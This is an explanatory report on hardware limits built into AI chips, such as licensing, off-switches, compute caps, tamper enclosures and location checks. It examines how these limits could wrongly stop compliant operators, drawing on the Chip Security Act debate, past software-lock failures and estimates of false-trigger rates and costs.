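# Appeals and overrides when hardware limits on AI chips stop legitimate work

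## What are hardware limits on AI chips, and what counts as a false trigger?

A hardware limit on an AI chip is a mechanism that can slow or stop computation when some condition occurs or an authorisation is missing. It may be built into the chip, its enclosure or its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators, which data centres use by the thousand to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them.

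Interest in such limits has two sources. One is export control. US law restricts the export of the most advanced chips to China, but the seller no longer knows where a chip is once a buyer resells it. *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. The other source is concern about the training of dangerous models in any country. Some governments have set thresholds for the computation used in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), but they rely on the figures that developers report. A limit inside the chip could enforce a rule where no inspector is present, but it could also stop work at a hospital, laboratory or company that has followed the rule.

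No government appears to require chips that shut themselves off, so there is no operating record to learn from. The evidence about them consists of engineering papers, bill texts and public statements by companies, lawmakers and advocates.

### The main designs

Under offline licensing, a chip runs for a set amount of work or time and then needs a new licence, which is a digitally signed message from an issuer. The issuer might be a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of governments. "Offline" means that someone can carry the licence to the chip on a storage device, so a data centre with no internet connection can still comply. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a version that needs no new hardware, only firmware checks, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and a small secure memory that keeps its contents when the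 power is off. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has all of these, and the paper estimates that existing chips with such features could support licensing within a year. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Washington think tank CNAS outlined a sturdier design, in which a dedicated security module blocks the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its licence are up to date.

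A chip with a single checkpoint gives a well-equipped attacker only one target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, that each control a simple but necessary operation, such as addition or data routing. Each block stores a usage allowance, which is the amount of work it will still permit. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block halts its part of the chip. A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. Petrie made stopping the default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room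 with no network.

A compute cap limits the total FLOP that a chip, a cluster or a training run may use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof caps as part of an international scheme for pausing the largest training runs. Its examples of regulatory thresholds include 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for the capacity of a cluster. A cluster with that capacity, running at full rated speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. The main difficulty is counting the operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, points out that the H100 already has counters for its operations. However, engineers built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Each counter also records only one chip's work, so a cap on a training run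 needs a trusted way to add up the counts from thousands of chips. It also needs a trusted way to tell one run from the next.

Tamper-responsive enclosures protect chips from physical attack. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that responds to an attempt to open it by wiping the secrets inside, including the private key with which the chip signs statements about its work. An optional setting also destroys the chip's ability to compute by blowing many microscopic fuses. The detection system is isolated from everything else so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A milder alternative, the tamper-evident enclosure, keeps a permanent trace of any interference but leaves the chip running. CNAS considered this potentially sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally, and Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right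 standard for governance hardware in general. An innocent operator's technician can explain a broken seal to an inspector, whereas blown fuses can't be repaired even if the operator wins an appeal.

The same paper by Petrie and colleagues combines such an enclosure with a second processor to produce flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. It mainly verifies claims, for instance that an operator trained a model with less than a stated number of FLOP, without revealing anything else about the model. It can optionally enforce rules, which might require an unexpired licence for large runs or the approval of several governments before a run begins. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could control the rules. The processor could also block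 the chip if the operator misses a compulsory firmware update, due every three months in the paper's example. FlexHEG can therefore implement most of the other limits, and can fail in the same ways they do. Ansari adds that one guarantee processor is easier to shield than thousands of scattered blocks but creates a single point of failure.

Location verification often appears in the same proposals, although by itself it does not stop a chip from working. Trusted servers at known places, called landmarks, send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen landmarks would be enough, at a cost below $1 million over several years. The method gives the chip's approximate position, to within about 50 miles according to the CAIS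 Action Fund. It becomes a hardware limit only when the result is used to lock the chip. Petrie and colleagues mention chips that would stop operating if they could not verify that a trusted landmark was nearby.

### Telling a false trigger from its lookalikes

A false trigger occurs when a hardware limit acts against an operator who has not broken the rule the limit enforces. The operator is the organisation running the chips, and its customers or patients are the users. The rule is the policy behind the mechanism, such as a ban on moving the chip to an embargoed country or on training a model above a certain size. A missing licence is only evidence that the operator may have broken that rule. If a university's chips stop because a broken cable kept a licence renewal from arriving, the trigger is false, even though the hardware worked as designed.

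Chips can also stop for other reasons. Suppose a treaty caps every computation at 10^25 FLOP, and a climate laboratory's simulation passes the cap. The chips stop, and the trigger is correct. The rule may well be a bad one, in which case the laboratory needs an exemption or an amendment to the treaty. Now suppose the treaty caps only AI training, and the monitoring system mistakes the climate simulation for a training run. This trigger is false because the laboratory has not broken the rule. Such a mistake is quite possible with crude sensors. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics.

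An issuer may also refuse a licence on purpose, perhaps because of a sanctions decision or a trade dispute. The operator may have done nothing wrong, and the refusal may even be unlawful, but the issuer intended the stop, so the operator is disputing a decision rather than an error. Ansari regards this power as the main objection to remote disabling, since it would give its holder geopolitical leverage that many states will not accept. A workable test is whether the issuer would still have stopped this operator if it had known the true facts. An official who confused two serial numbers would not have, so that stop counts as a false trigger even though a person refused the licence.

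Chips also break, and they slow down when they overheat. If no limit has acted, there is no trigger to dispute, and the operator should call the repair service. With embedded off-switches, it could be hard to tell whether a limit has acted. The chip's computation becomes faulty when security blocks halt, but damaged circuits can have the same effect, so an operator would need a log showing which blocks had halted and why. If a defective tamper sensor stops a healthy chip, the trigger is false, because the limit acted against someone who had broken no rule.

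### Fail-closed and fail-open

When a check cannot be completed, a fail-closed limit stops the chip, while a fail-open limit lets it run. The difference matters greatly to, for example, a hospital whose data centre loses all outside contact for several weeks. Under Petrie's design, the chips would work until their usage allowance ran out and then halt, whatever the reason for the lost contact. Under the location check that the CAIS Action Fund describes, the landmarks would get no replies and someone might have to report the failure, but the chips would continue to process scans.

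A fail-open limit lets a chip keep working whenever it loses its connection. This makes it close to useless against a smuggler who cuts the connection deliberately, and off-switches exist largely to stop such people. To protect users like the hospital, Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. The paper's security goals include preventing anyone from exploiting the blocks to stop legitimate use, but it leaves others to work out how the issuer should decide. A fail-closed chip can still stop legitimate work if the issuer wrongly withholds a licence or the licence doesn't arrive.

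### What exists in late 2026

Most of the stronger designs have not been built. In April 2026 Ansari rated embedded off-switches, on-chip compute metering and flexHEG as requiring research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Licensing rates higher if it builds on security features that chip firms already sell, and lower if it has to withstand a state with physical access to the chips. Software-based location checks need engineering effort but no fundamental research, and according to the CAIS Action Fund, prototypes already work on H100s. Milder controls exist in commercial products such as Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features by licence.

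CNAS estimates that leading chip firms would take between 18 months and four years to develop a hardened security module. Ansari cites a further four years before enough chips in use would have the mechanism. The total is five and a half to eight years from the start of serious work.

The closest thing to a legal mandate is the Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 to find smuggled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls, advanced it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The committee's version would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern.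 Periodic on-site audits and location pings both qualify. A revised text that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June also lists attestations by a trusted company that keeps control of the chips (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), so some operators could comply without any new code on the chip.

The committee's version provides that if a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the failure is reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. The rule must account for a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. Huizenga's text softens this duty by saying that the Secretary "may" include it in the final rule. Under either version, a false alarm would lead to a report and perhaps an investigation, but the chips would keep running.

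Huizenga's text excludes chips inside the United States and chips that are not designed or marketed for AI data centres. It also provides that nothing in the Act should be read as directing the Secretary to require physical changes to chips for location checks, or a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The CAIS Action Fund, quoting similar words from an earlier draft, calls this clause an explicit ban on kill switches, which seems too strong. The clause means the Act does not order kill switches, but it does not plainly forbid the Secretary from choosing to require one, and it leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged.

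The bill leaves stronger measures to later study. Within two years of enactment, the Secretary would have to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, and consider their costs, effect on performance and any new vulnerabilities. The Secretary could then require suitable mechanisms within another two years. Rehman, who thinks this schedule is far too slow, counts up to four years, so an Act signed in December 2026 might not bring requirements until the end of 2030. If the bill ever leads to chips that lock, this study is the most likely route.

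On 9 December 2026 the Act was not yet law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included the Act and two other export-control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Hearings about the diversion of Nvidia's chips to China had added momentum. Negotiators may have changed the wording since June, so the March and June texts are only a guide to the final provisions.

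### Nvidia's objection and the supporters' reply

The dispute over kill switches escalated at the end of July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market within US export limits. The company denied that its chips had back doors, and days later it published a general case against back doors and kill switches, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

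That case is mainly about security. A remote control in every chip is a single point of failure, and hackers or hostile governments with access to it could switch off other people's machines. Nvidia cites as a precedent the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also lists uses of its GPUs, including CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers and air-traffic radar, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. The list is a weaker argument against the Chip Security Act than it seems, because Huizenga's text excludes chips that are not meant for AI data centres, though the concern is stronger for a hospital that sends its scans to a foreign data centre running American chips.

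Supporters of the bill say it contains nothing of the kind. According to the CAIS Action Fund, a location check can arrive as a software update, runs separately from the chip's main work and cannot slow or stop it. The company receives the location data and notifies the authorities only if there is credible evidence of diversion or tampering. To support its case, the group also quotes Nvidia as saying that software features under the user's control are not hardware back doors. But Nvidia had written "optional software features", and the group left out "optional". A check that the law requires is not optional, at least for an operator who cannot use audits or attestations instead.

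The industry's argument that chip tracking may be infeasible has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In early December, however, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that the company would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

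The two sides are largely arguing about different mechanisms. Most of Nvidia's objection doesn't apply to a bill that requires reports, but it does apply to off-switches and to flexHEG with enforcement turned on, and the designers concede part of it. Petrie accepts that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licence-signing keys would permanently disable the chips. The proposed defences are backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum of independent parties who must cooperate before anyone can use a key. A quorum makes theft harder, but it also means an innocent operator must wait for more signatures. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories among the open problems of shared control.

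## How can a hardware limit stop legitimate work by mistake?

The engineering papers describe how hardware limits should work, so seeing how the limits could wrongly stop a compliant operator takes some inference. Practical experience comes from locks on older products, and between 2007 and 2022 three of these locks blocked customers who had paid.

### The licence cycle

In Petrie's off-switch design, the usage allowance resets to zero whenever a chip restarts, so the operator needs a new licence before the chip can do any work. This is a nuisance for one chip, but after a power cut every chip in the building needs a new licence at the same moment. If a storm cuts the power and also damages the network connection, restoring the power won't be enough to restart the work.

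Each block then generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip sends these numbers to the issuer, probably through the operator. A licence works only for the nonce that the issuer signed, which prevents a thief from reusing an old licence. It also prevents an honest operator from keeping a spare licence for the next power cut, since the blocks will have new numbers by then. A defective random-number generator, or a fault in the circuit that gathers the numbers, could stop a single chip at this stage. A cautious security team could also stop chips by holding back the outgoing data. Petrie puts this data at about 10 kilobytes and expects it to worry operators of some data centres that have no outside connection, because someone could smuggle secrets out in it. If a hospital holds the file back for inspection, its chips get no licence even though it has broken no rule.

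The issuer next decides whether the operator may run the chip, and signs the licence with a private key. Faults at this step would spread furthest, because every chip depends on the same service. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day. People could check only a tiny fraction of these, so an error in the issuer's database or software would take effect automatically.

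The earlier firmware version, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, needs only one licence per chip at a time and leaves more room for clerical error. Operators might apply by email or through a web portal, listing the ID of each chip and perhaps its owner, purpose and location. A single mistyped ID could send a licence to the wrong chip. The regulator could also stop licensing any chips that a random inspection failed to find, even if the operator had only sent them away for repair. If a frontier AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities, the regulator could delay licences for everyone, though a deliberate delay would not be a false trigger.

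When the licence arrives, the chip checks it. The firmware version applies four tests:

- the licence must name this chip;
- its serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used;
- the amount of work it grants must be plausible;
- its signature must match the regulator's public key.

A genuine licence can fail each of these checks. If a technician loads licence 8 before licence 7, for example, the chip will never accept licence 7. The public key is part of the firmware, so an update that contained the wrong key would make every updated chip reject every valid licence until the manufacturer released another update. The off-switch design avoids this by building the key into the circuit, where nobody can change it later, even to correct a mistake.

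The firmware version also has to record which licences a chip has used, and it does this with leftover one-way fuses, of which a chip may have only tens or hundreds. If each licence uses up one fuse and each restart requires a new licence, an operator with an unreliable power supply could run out of fuses, and the chip could then never accept another licence. The paper's remedy is to make each licence cover more work. That reduces routine renewals but does little about restarts, because the unused part of a licence is lost when the power goes off. By contrast, a variant of the off-switch design has 2,000 fuse bits per block, enough for daily licences over five years.

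Spare licences would protect an operator against many of the faults described so far, and the firmware version allows a chip to store several. But the same paper lists stockpiling as a form of attack, since an operator with a stockpile can keep operating after the regulator has halted approvals. It suggests that regulators demand proof that an operator has used its old licences before granting new ones. Any such limit that stops a thief from keeping spare licences would also stop a hospital from keeping them.

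A valid licence raises the chip's allowance, which the chip then uses up. The sample licence in the firmware paper grants 10^15 clock cycles, enough for about six to twelve days at one to two billion cycles a second. Two proposed security features could end this period early. One compares several meters and discards the remaining allowance if they disagree, so a single faulty meter could cause the operator to lose the rest of the licence. The other, an optional addition to the off-switch design, resets the allowance when it detects the sudden voltage changes that attackers use to make a chip skip a check. A disturbance in the building's power supply might look much the same, and it would reach every chip on that supply.

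Petrie also acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate use, and expects the methods that chip designers already use for other circuits to keep the risk down. That is reasonable, but the risk grows with the number of blocks. Although a thief has to defeat most of them, an honest operator needs practically all of them to work, each with its own valid licence, because one dead block can be enough to spoil the chip's results. A manufacturing defect would affect one chip, but a design error would affect every chip of that model, and a software update couldn't change the circuit.

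### Sensors, meters and classifiers

Tamper sensors could stop legitimate work if they mistake ordinary conditions in a data centre for an attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that false alerts from tamper-responsive enclosures could interfere with training, and that even a low rate per chip could cause serious problems in a cluster of thousands. It describes sensors that measure the enclosure's electrical resistance and capacitance, and others that send radio waves through the enclosure and monitor the reflections. The paper does not list innocent causes of false alerts, but heat and vibration are two plausible ones. Resistance changes with temperature, and AI chips draw hundreds of watts. Vibration from a fan could loosen a part and alter the reflections.

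Maintenance is probably the hardest case, because the sensor is designed to detect the same actions a repair technician performs. Chips and network equipment in large clusters fail regularly and need replacing. O'Gara and colleagues accept that some enclosures would prevent operators from reaching the chips for repairs. They also discuss a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data at high speed only with one another and that shut down if someone connects a chip from outside the group, such as a replacement for a broken one. Whether operators could update the membership list securely is still an open research question in the paper, so an ordinary repair could shut down the whole group.

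Meters raise a different problem because none of them measures exactly what a rule is meant to limit. O'Gara and colleagues list several quantities a meter might count, including arithmetic operations, data moved to and from memory, energy and clock cycles. A chip that runs hot may use more energy for the same calculation. A chip waiting for data may keep counting cycles while doing no useful work. If a training run crashes and the operator repeats a day's work from a checkpoint, the meter will count that day twice, and a run that should have finished below a compute cap could hit it. Whoever writes the rule would have to say whether repeated work counts. Unlike a broken meter, which would affect one chip, a bad counting method would affect every chip that used it.

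Some rules apply only to AI training, and enforcing them requires a classifier, a program used to guess from outside what kind of work a cluster is doing. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the signs of large-scale training include the number of chips, steady use near peak capacity and particular patterns of communication between chips. A large scientific simulation can share at least the first two. Developers can hide a training run by adding irrelevant calculations, and a regulator who responds by broadening the definition of a suspicious pattern will flag more scientific work by mistake. An error would normally stop the whole job, because the classifier is applied to the activity of the whole cluster. Simple licensing avoids this kind of error because it doesn't depend on what the chip is working on.

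### Wrong places, old records and bad orders

Location verification can go wrong when the network is slow. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so each extra millisecond in a round trip adds roughly 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. O'Gara and colleagues point out that congestion and indirect routes both add delay. They suggest that when a reply is suspiciously slow and the measurements can't rule out a forbidden location, a regulator could assume that the chip is there. This is a sensible rule for deciding where to send an inspector, but if it triggered a lock, it would stop chips because of a congested cable. Chips near the border of an embargoed country could tolerate the least delay. An attacker could also trigger the lock by flooding the landmark servers with traffic. The paper lists how to reduce false positives among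 the questions that still need research.

Ownership records can also be out of date. Suppose a start-up goes bankrupt and a university lawfully buys its chips at auction, but the issuer's register still lists the start-up as the owner. When the university applies for licences, the issuer may reasonably suspect theft. This scenario is a guess about how licences would be administered rather than a research finding. The error would be easy to correct once someone checked the bill of sale.

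An issuer's official could also name the wrong operator in an order, or an attacker could take over the system. O'Gara and colleagues warn that central control would attract attackers who wanted to disrupt legitimate AI work. How quickly an attacker could disrupt it depends on the design. Offline licensing has no "off" message, so someone who stole a signing key could hand out free licences but could not use the key to shut chips down. To stop chips, an attacker would have to block new licences or destroy the keys, and operators could keep working until their allowances ran out. An adjustable cap on the number of chips in a cluster is more vulnerable. The chips check the cap periodically and automatically limit or cut their communication with one another if someone with the right credentials has lowered it.

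### Why one stopped chip can halt thousands

Large-scale training often runs many copies of a model on different slices of the data. Each copy calculates how its parameters should change, and the chips average these changes before starting the next step, so that the copies stay identical. If one chip doesn't send its changes, the average can't be completed, and the other chips wait until the software times out and the job stops. The largest models are also too big for a single chip, so engineers divide each copy among many. If one of them stops, the copy loses the part of the model that chip held.

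The operator can usually put in a spare chip and resume from the last checkpoint, losing the work done since then. Under a licensing scheme, the spare needs its own licence, and if only a fixed set of chips may work together, it also needs permission to join the set. Some training software can drop the affected copy of the model and carry on with the rest, if the operator has prepared for that. It may be worse than a clean stop if a halted security block made a chip produce wrong numbers without shutting it down, because those numbers could enter the average and spread to every copy.

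Work that doesn't need this coordination is much less fragile. If a limit stopped one chip at a hospital that reads each scan on a separate chip, the hospital would lose only that chip's capacity.

### Which stops can be undone

How far a fault spreads depends mostly on what the chips share, such as a power supply, a network connection, a firmware version or an issuer. The entries below are inferences from the published designs.

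| Fault | What it could stop | What would restore the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Licence delayed in transit | One chip or a whole data centre | Delivery of the licence |
| Error in the issuer's software or database | Every chip that needs a renewal before the repair | A correction and new licences |
| Loss of every copy of a signing key | Every chip that depends on the key | New firmware, if the public key is in firmware; otherwise nothing |
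| No spare fuses for recording licences | One chip | Nothing |
| Faulty meter | One chip | A new licence, or a repair if the fault persists |
| Voltage disturbance mistaken for an attack | Every chip on the same power supply | New licences |
| Design error in the security blocks | Every chip of that model | Possibly nothing |
| Tamper alarm that deletes a start-up key | One chip, or many in an overheated room | Reloading the key, if the design allows it |
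| Tamper alarm that blows fuses | The same | Nothing |
| Simulation mistaken for AI training | The whole job | A corrected classification |
| Slow network mistaken for a forbidden location | Every chip behind the same connection | A new measurement |
| Old ownership record | Every chip in the sale | A corrected record |
| Mistaken or malicious order | Every chip that the order covers | Withdrawal of the order |

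Tamper responses are the main source of permanent stops. The mildest that O'Gara and colleagues list is deleting a key that the chip needs to start up, which some commercial security modules already do. The harsher ones they mention are blown fuses, high voltage, acid and a thin reactive layer that destroys the chip's surface when it ignites. Such measures make sense against a government laboratory trying to extract secrets or unlock thousands of chips, but a loose panel would trigger them too.

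The paper also proposes linking several tamper mechanisms so that they check and trigger one another. Requiring two sensors to agree before any response would reduce false alarms, but allowing any sensor to set off every response could let one faulty sensor destroy a healthy chip. O'Gara and colleagues propose the links to make attacks harder to plan, but a designer who wanted to protect innocent operators would use only the checking.

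Even a reversible stop can cause permanent loss. The operator loses any work done since the last checkpoint, and some tamper responses would delete the model stored inside the enclosure. An operator with no other copy of the model could win an appeal and get the chip working again without recovering the model.

### Three locks that failed

In August 2008, a time limit left on by mistake caused a failure in VMware's ESX software, which lets one physical server run many virtual machines. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) explained that the company had failed to switch off the limit in Update 2 of version 3.5. On 12 August, the update's licence expired on every server that had installed it. Customers could no longer start a virtual machine, wake a suspended one or move one to an affected server. The first reports on VMware's customer forum came from Australia, where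 the date changed early.

VMware issued a patch at about 9 pm that day, more than a day after the failure began in Australia, but could not say how many customers were using the update (Babcock, 2008, *VMware Issues Patch For Hypervisor Bug*). *VMware Fixing Flaws Found After ESX, ESXi 3.5 Update Problems* (Ferguson, 2008) dates the full repair to 14 August and reports that VMware later removed such time limits from all maintenance releases of its enterprise products. Ferguson also wrote that virtual machines shut down at midnight, but this is probably wrong, since Babcock and Kilham (2008), the Australian customer who raised the alarm, both reported that machines already running were unaffected.

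A faulty firmware update could do something similar to licensed chips. Every machine with the same code failed on the same date, and the problem affected restarts. The repair also caused some disruption, because VMware first told customers to move their virtual machines elsewhere or switch them off before installing the patch. A customer asked whether VMware could open a licensing back door within the hour as a stopgap, but the company replied that there wasn't one.

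A year earlier, in August 2007, an error at the issuer's end caused Microsoft's servers to reject valid copies of Windows. Someone had sent unfinished code to the live servers of Windows Genuine Advantage, the service that checked whether a computer's copy was legitimate. Microsoft's *So what happened?* recounts that engineers reversed the change in under thirty minutes and assumed they had fixed everything. This repaired activation, the step that registers a new copy, but the servers kept failing legitimate computers in later checks, and Microsoft's monitoring did not show it. The fault lasted from about 3:30 pm on Friday to 11:15 am on Saturday, Pacific time, and affected fewer than 12,000 computers, according to Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007).

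The harm was small because users lost only some visual effects, a performance feature, optional updates and part of the built-in malware protection. Their computers kept working and still received security updates. Even so, one software developer in Germany commented that they had accused their son and their daughter's friend of stealing the licence key.

The Windows service was fail-open, meaning that every copy passed if Microsoft's servers were down. This did not help, because the servers were running and rejected valid copies. A mistaken refusal from the issuer could stop a fail-open chip in the same way.

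The Polish train case is more serious, and the parties still dispute the facts. In 2022 an independent workshop, SPS, was servicing eleven Impuls trains for the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie. It had won the contract with a bid of about $5.5 million, some $750,000 less than the bid from the trains' manufacturer, Newag. According to London Reconnections, when SPS reassembled the first train, the onboard computer showed that the train was ready to run, but no power reached the motors and the technicians couldn't find the cause. Railway Technology reports that four trains would not start. The operator concluded that SPS lacked the skill for the job, and SPS faced penalties that reached 2 million zloty, or about €462,000, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023).

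SPS hired Dragon Sector, security researchers who say they found deliberate locks in the software. By their account, one lock prevented a train from starting after it had stood still for ten days, apparently on the assumption that a train idle that long must be in a workshop. It also stopped trains that operators had parked in a shed. The researchers say they later found a version tied to the locations of SPS and other competing workshops. Newag denies programming any intentional failures and has suggested that competitors interfered with the software.

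No court has settled the matter. Poland's national prosecutor told parliament of a criminal investigation in Kraków covering several dozen Newag trains (Prokurator Krajowy, 2024), and in May 2025 the infrastructure ministry wrote that prosecutors there still had the case (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). Grabiec (2024) stated in a government reply that the rail regulator had no evidence of a breach of safety requirements and no legal ground to withdraw the trains.

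If Dragon Sector is right, the ten-day lock stopped trains it wasn't meant to stop, because it treated standing still as a sign that a train was in a workshop. A chip that treats steady heavy use as a sign of AI training could make the same kind of mistake. VMware and Microsoft admitted their errors and had a fix ready in about a day. Newag admitted nothing, and Railway Supply reports that the trains that had been failing since the spring returned to service only in August. In the meantime SPS took the blame, and no error message showed that anything other than its own work was at fault.

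## How often might false triggers happen, and what would they cost?

Nobody has field data on false triggers in AI chips, because nobody is known to have run large numbers of chips under a limit that could stop them. The Chip Security Act would not produce such data at first, since its checks don't stop chips. Even a trial would need careful record-keeping, because a chip stopped by a hardware limit could easily be mistaken for a broken one if the limit had no fault code of its own. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of breakdowns on a 504-GPU training cluster, relies on numeric fault codes that Nvidia's driver writes to a log, and it leaves out faults that have no code.

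Any estimate therefore has to combine an assumed rate of false triggers with measured quantities, mainly how often large clusters break down for other reasons and what an hour of chip time costs. The assumed rate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, but the estimate still helps to separate expensive errors from those an operator would barely notice.

### From one chip to ten thousand

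Let q be the probability that a limit wrongly stops a particular chip on a particular day. The probability that the chip has no false trigger that day is 1 − q. If false triggers on different chips are independent, the probability that none of N chips has one is (1 − q)^N, so the probability of at least one false trigger is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a longer period, the exponent is N times the number of days.

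Three hypothetical operators show how much the number of chips matters. A hospital runs a diagnostic service on 64 chips, each reading scans independently. A university runs a month-long climate simulation on 1,000 chips, and a company trains a commercial AI model on 10,000. Suppose q is one in a million, so that an average chip would go about 2,700 years between false triggers.

| Operator | Chips | At least one false trigger in a day | In 30 days | In a year |
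|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 64 | 0.006% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| University | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 31% |
| Company | 10,000 | 1% | 26% | 97% |

The company should expect three or four false triggers a year, even though each chip is extremely reliable. If q were one in 100,000, the company would have a 95% chance of at least one false trigger in any month. Ordinary faults add up in the same way. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average. In less than half an hour, a link would probably fail and stop a training job there.

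The formula fails when one cause affects many chips. If q is still one in a million, but every false trigger comes from a firmware bug that stops all 10,000 chips together, the company would have a false trigger once in 2,700 years instead of once every hundred days. Fewer false triggers would mean fewer interruptions to its training run, which a single stopped chip can halt anyway, but each time the spare chips would stop too. The hospital would lose its whole service instead of one sixty-fourth of it.

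The rate of shared faults depends much more on how often an issuer or manufacturer makes a serious mistake than on the number of chips. The failures at VMware and Microsoft show that such mistakes happen, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### Ordinary breakdowns as a yardstick

Large training runs already stop several times a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the usual eight GPUs per server, that would mean about three interruptions a day for the company with 10,000 chips. The same paper gives a failure rate of one every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which scales down to about eight a day. The rates differ, perhaps because larger clusters need more layers of network equipment, so a range of three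 to eight seems fair. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 run of 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. That is nearly five a day for 10,000 chips, which is within the range.

At the assumed rate, the company would see one false trigger for every 300 to 800 ordinary interruptions. The two would be equally common only if q reached roughly three to eight in 10,000.

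Most of these interruptions are short. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs was doing useful training 95–97% of the time despite about nine interruptions a day, so each one took up roughly five to eight minutes. A training system called ByteRobust reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, almost the size of the imaginary company's cluster. Recovery is harder on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time would be left for training. They raised this to 80% by restarting only the affected copy of the model while the others kept training.

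An isolated false trigger would be a small nuisance if the company could replace the stopped chip as easily as a broken one. Meta saves time by keeping spare servers ready, but under a licensing scheme the spares would need valid licences too. A limit that corrupted a chip's results without stopping it would be harder to deal with. Meta recorded 37 interruptions involving numerical errors. Its engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took between several hours and several days.

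Small operators can also compare false triggers with ordinary breakdowns. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on failure recovery in systems that serve AI models, cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2–5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If this rate applies to servers, a hospital with eight of them would have a failure every three to six months. At a false-trigger rate of one in a million per chip-day, it would have a false trigger about once in 43 years. The hospital should already have a plan for losing one server, but it may not have one for losing all eight at once.

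### What a stoppage costs

Rental prices give a rough value for lost chip time. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in transactions with specialist cloud companies, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table uses the lower price. Its last column shows the value of the work lost if a job is stopped on its 20th day and the operator has saved no progress.

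| Operator | One hour | One day | One week | Work lost on day 20 without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $175 | $4,200 | $29,000 | Only the scans in progress |
| University | $2,700 | $66,000 | $460,000 | $1.3 million |
| Company | $27,000 | $660,000 | $4.6 million | $13 million |

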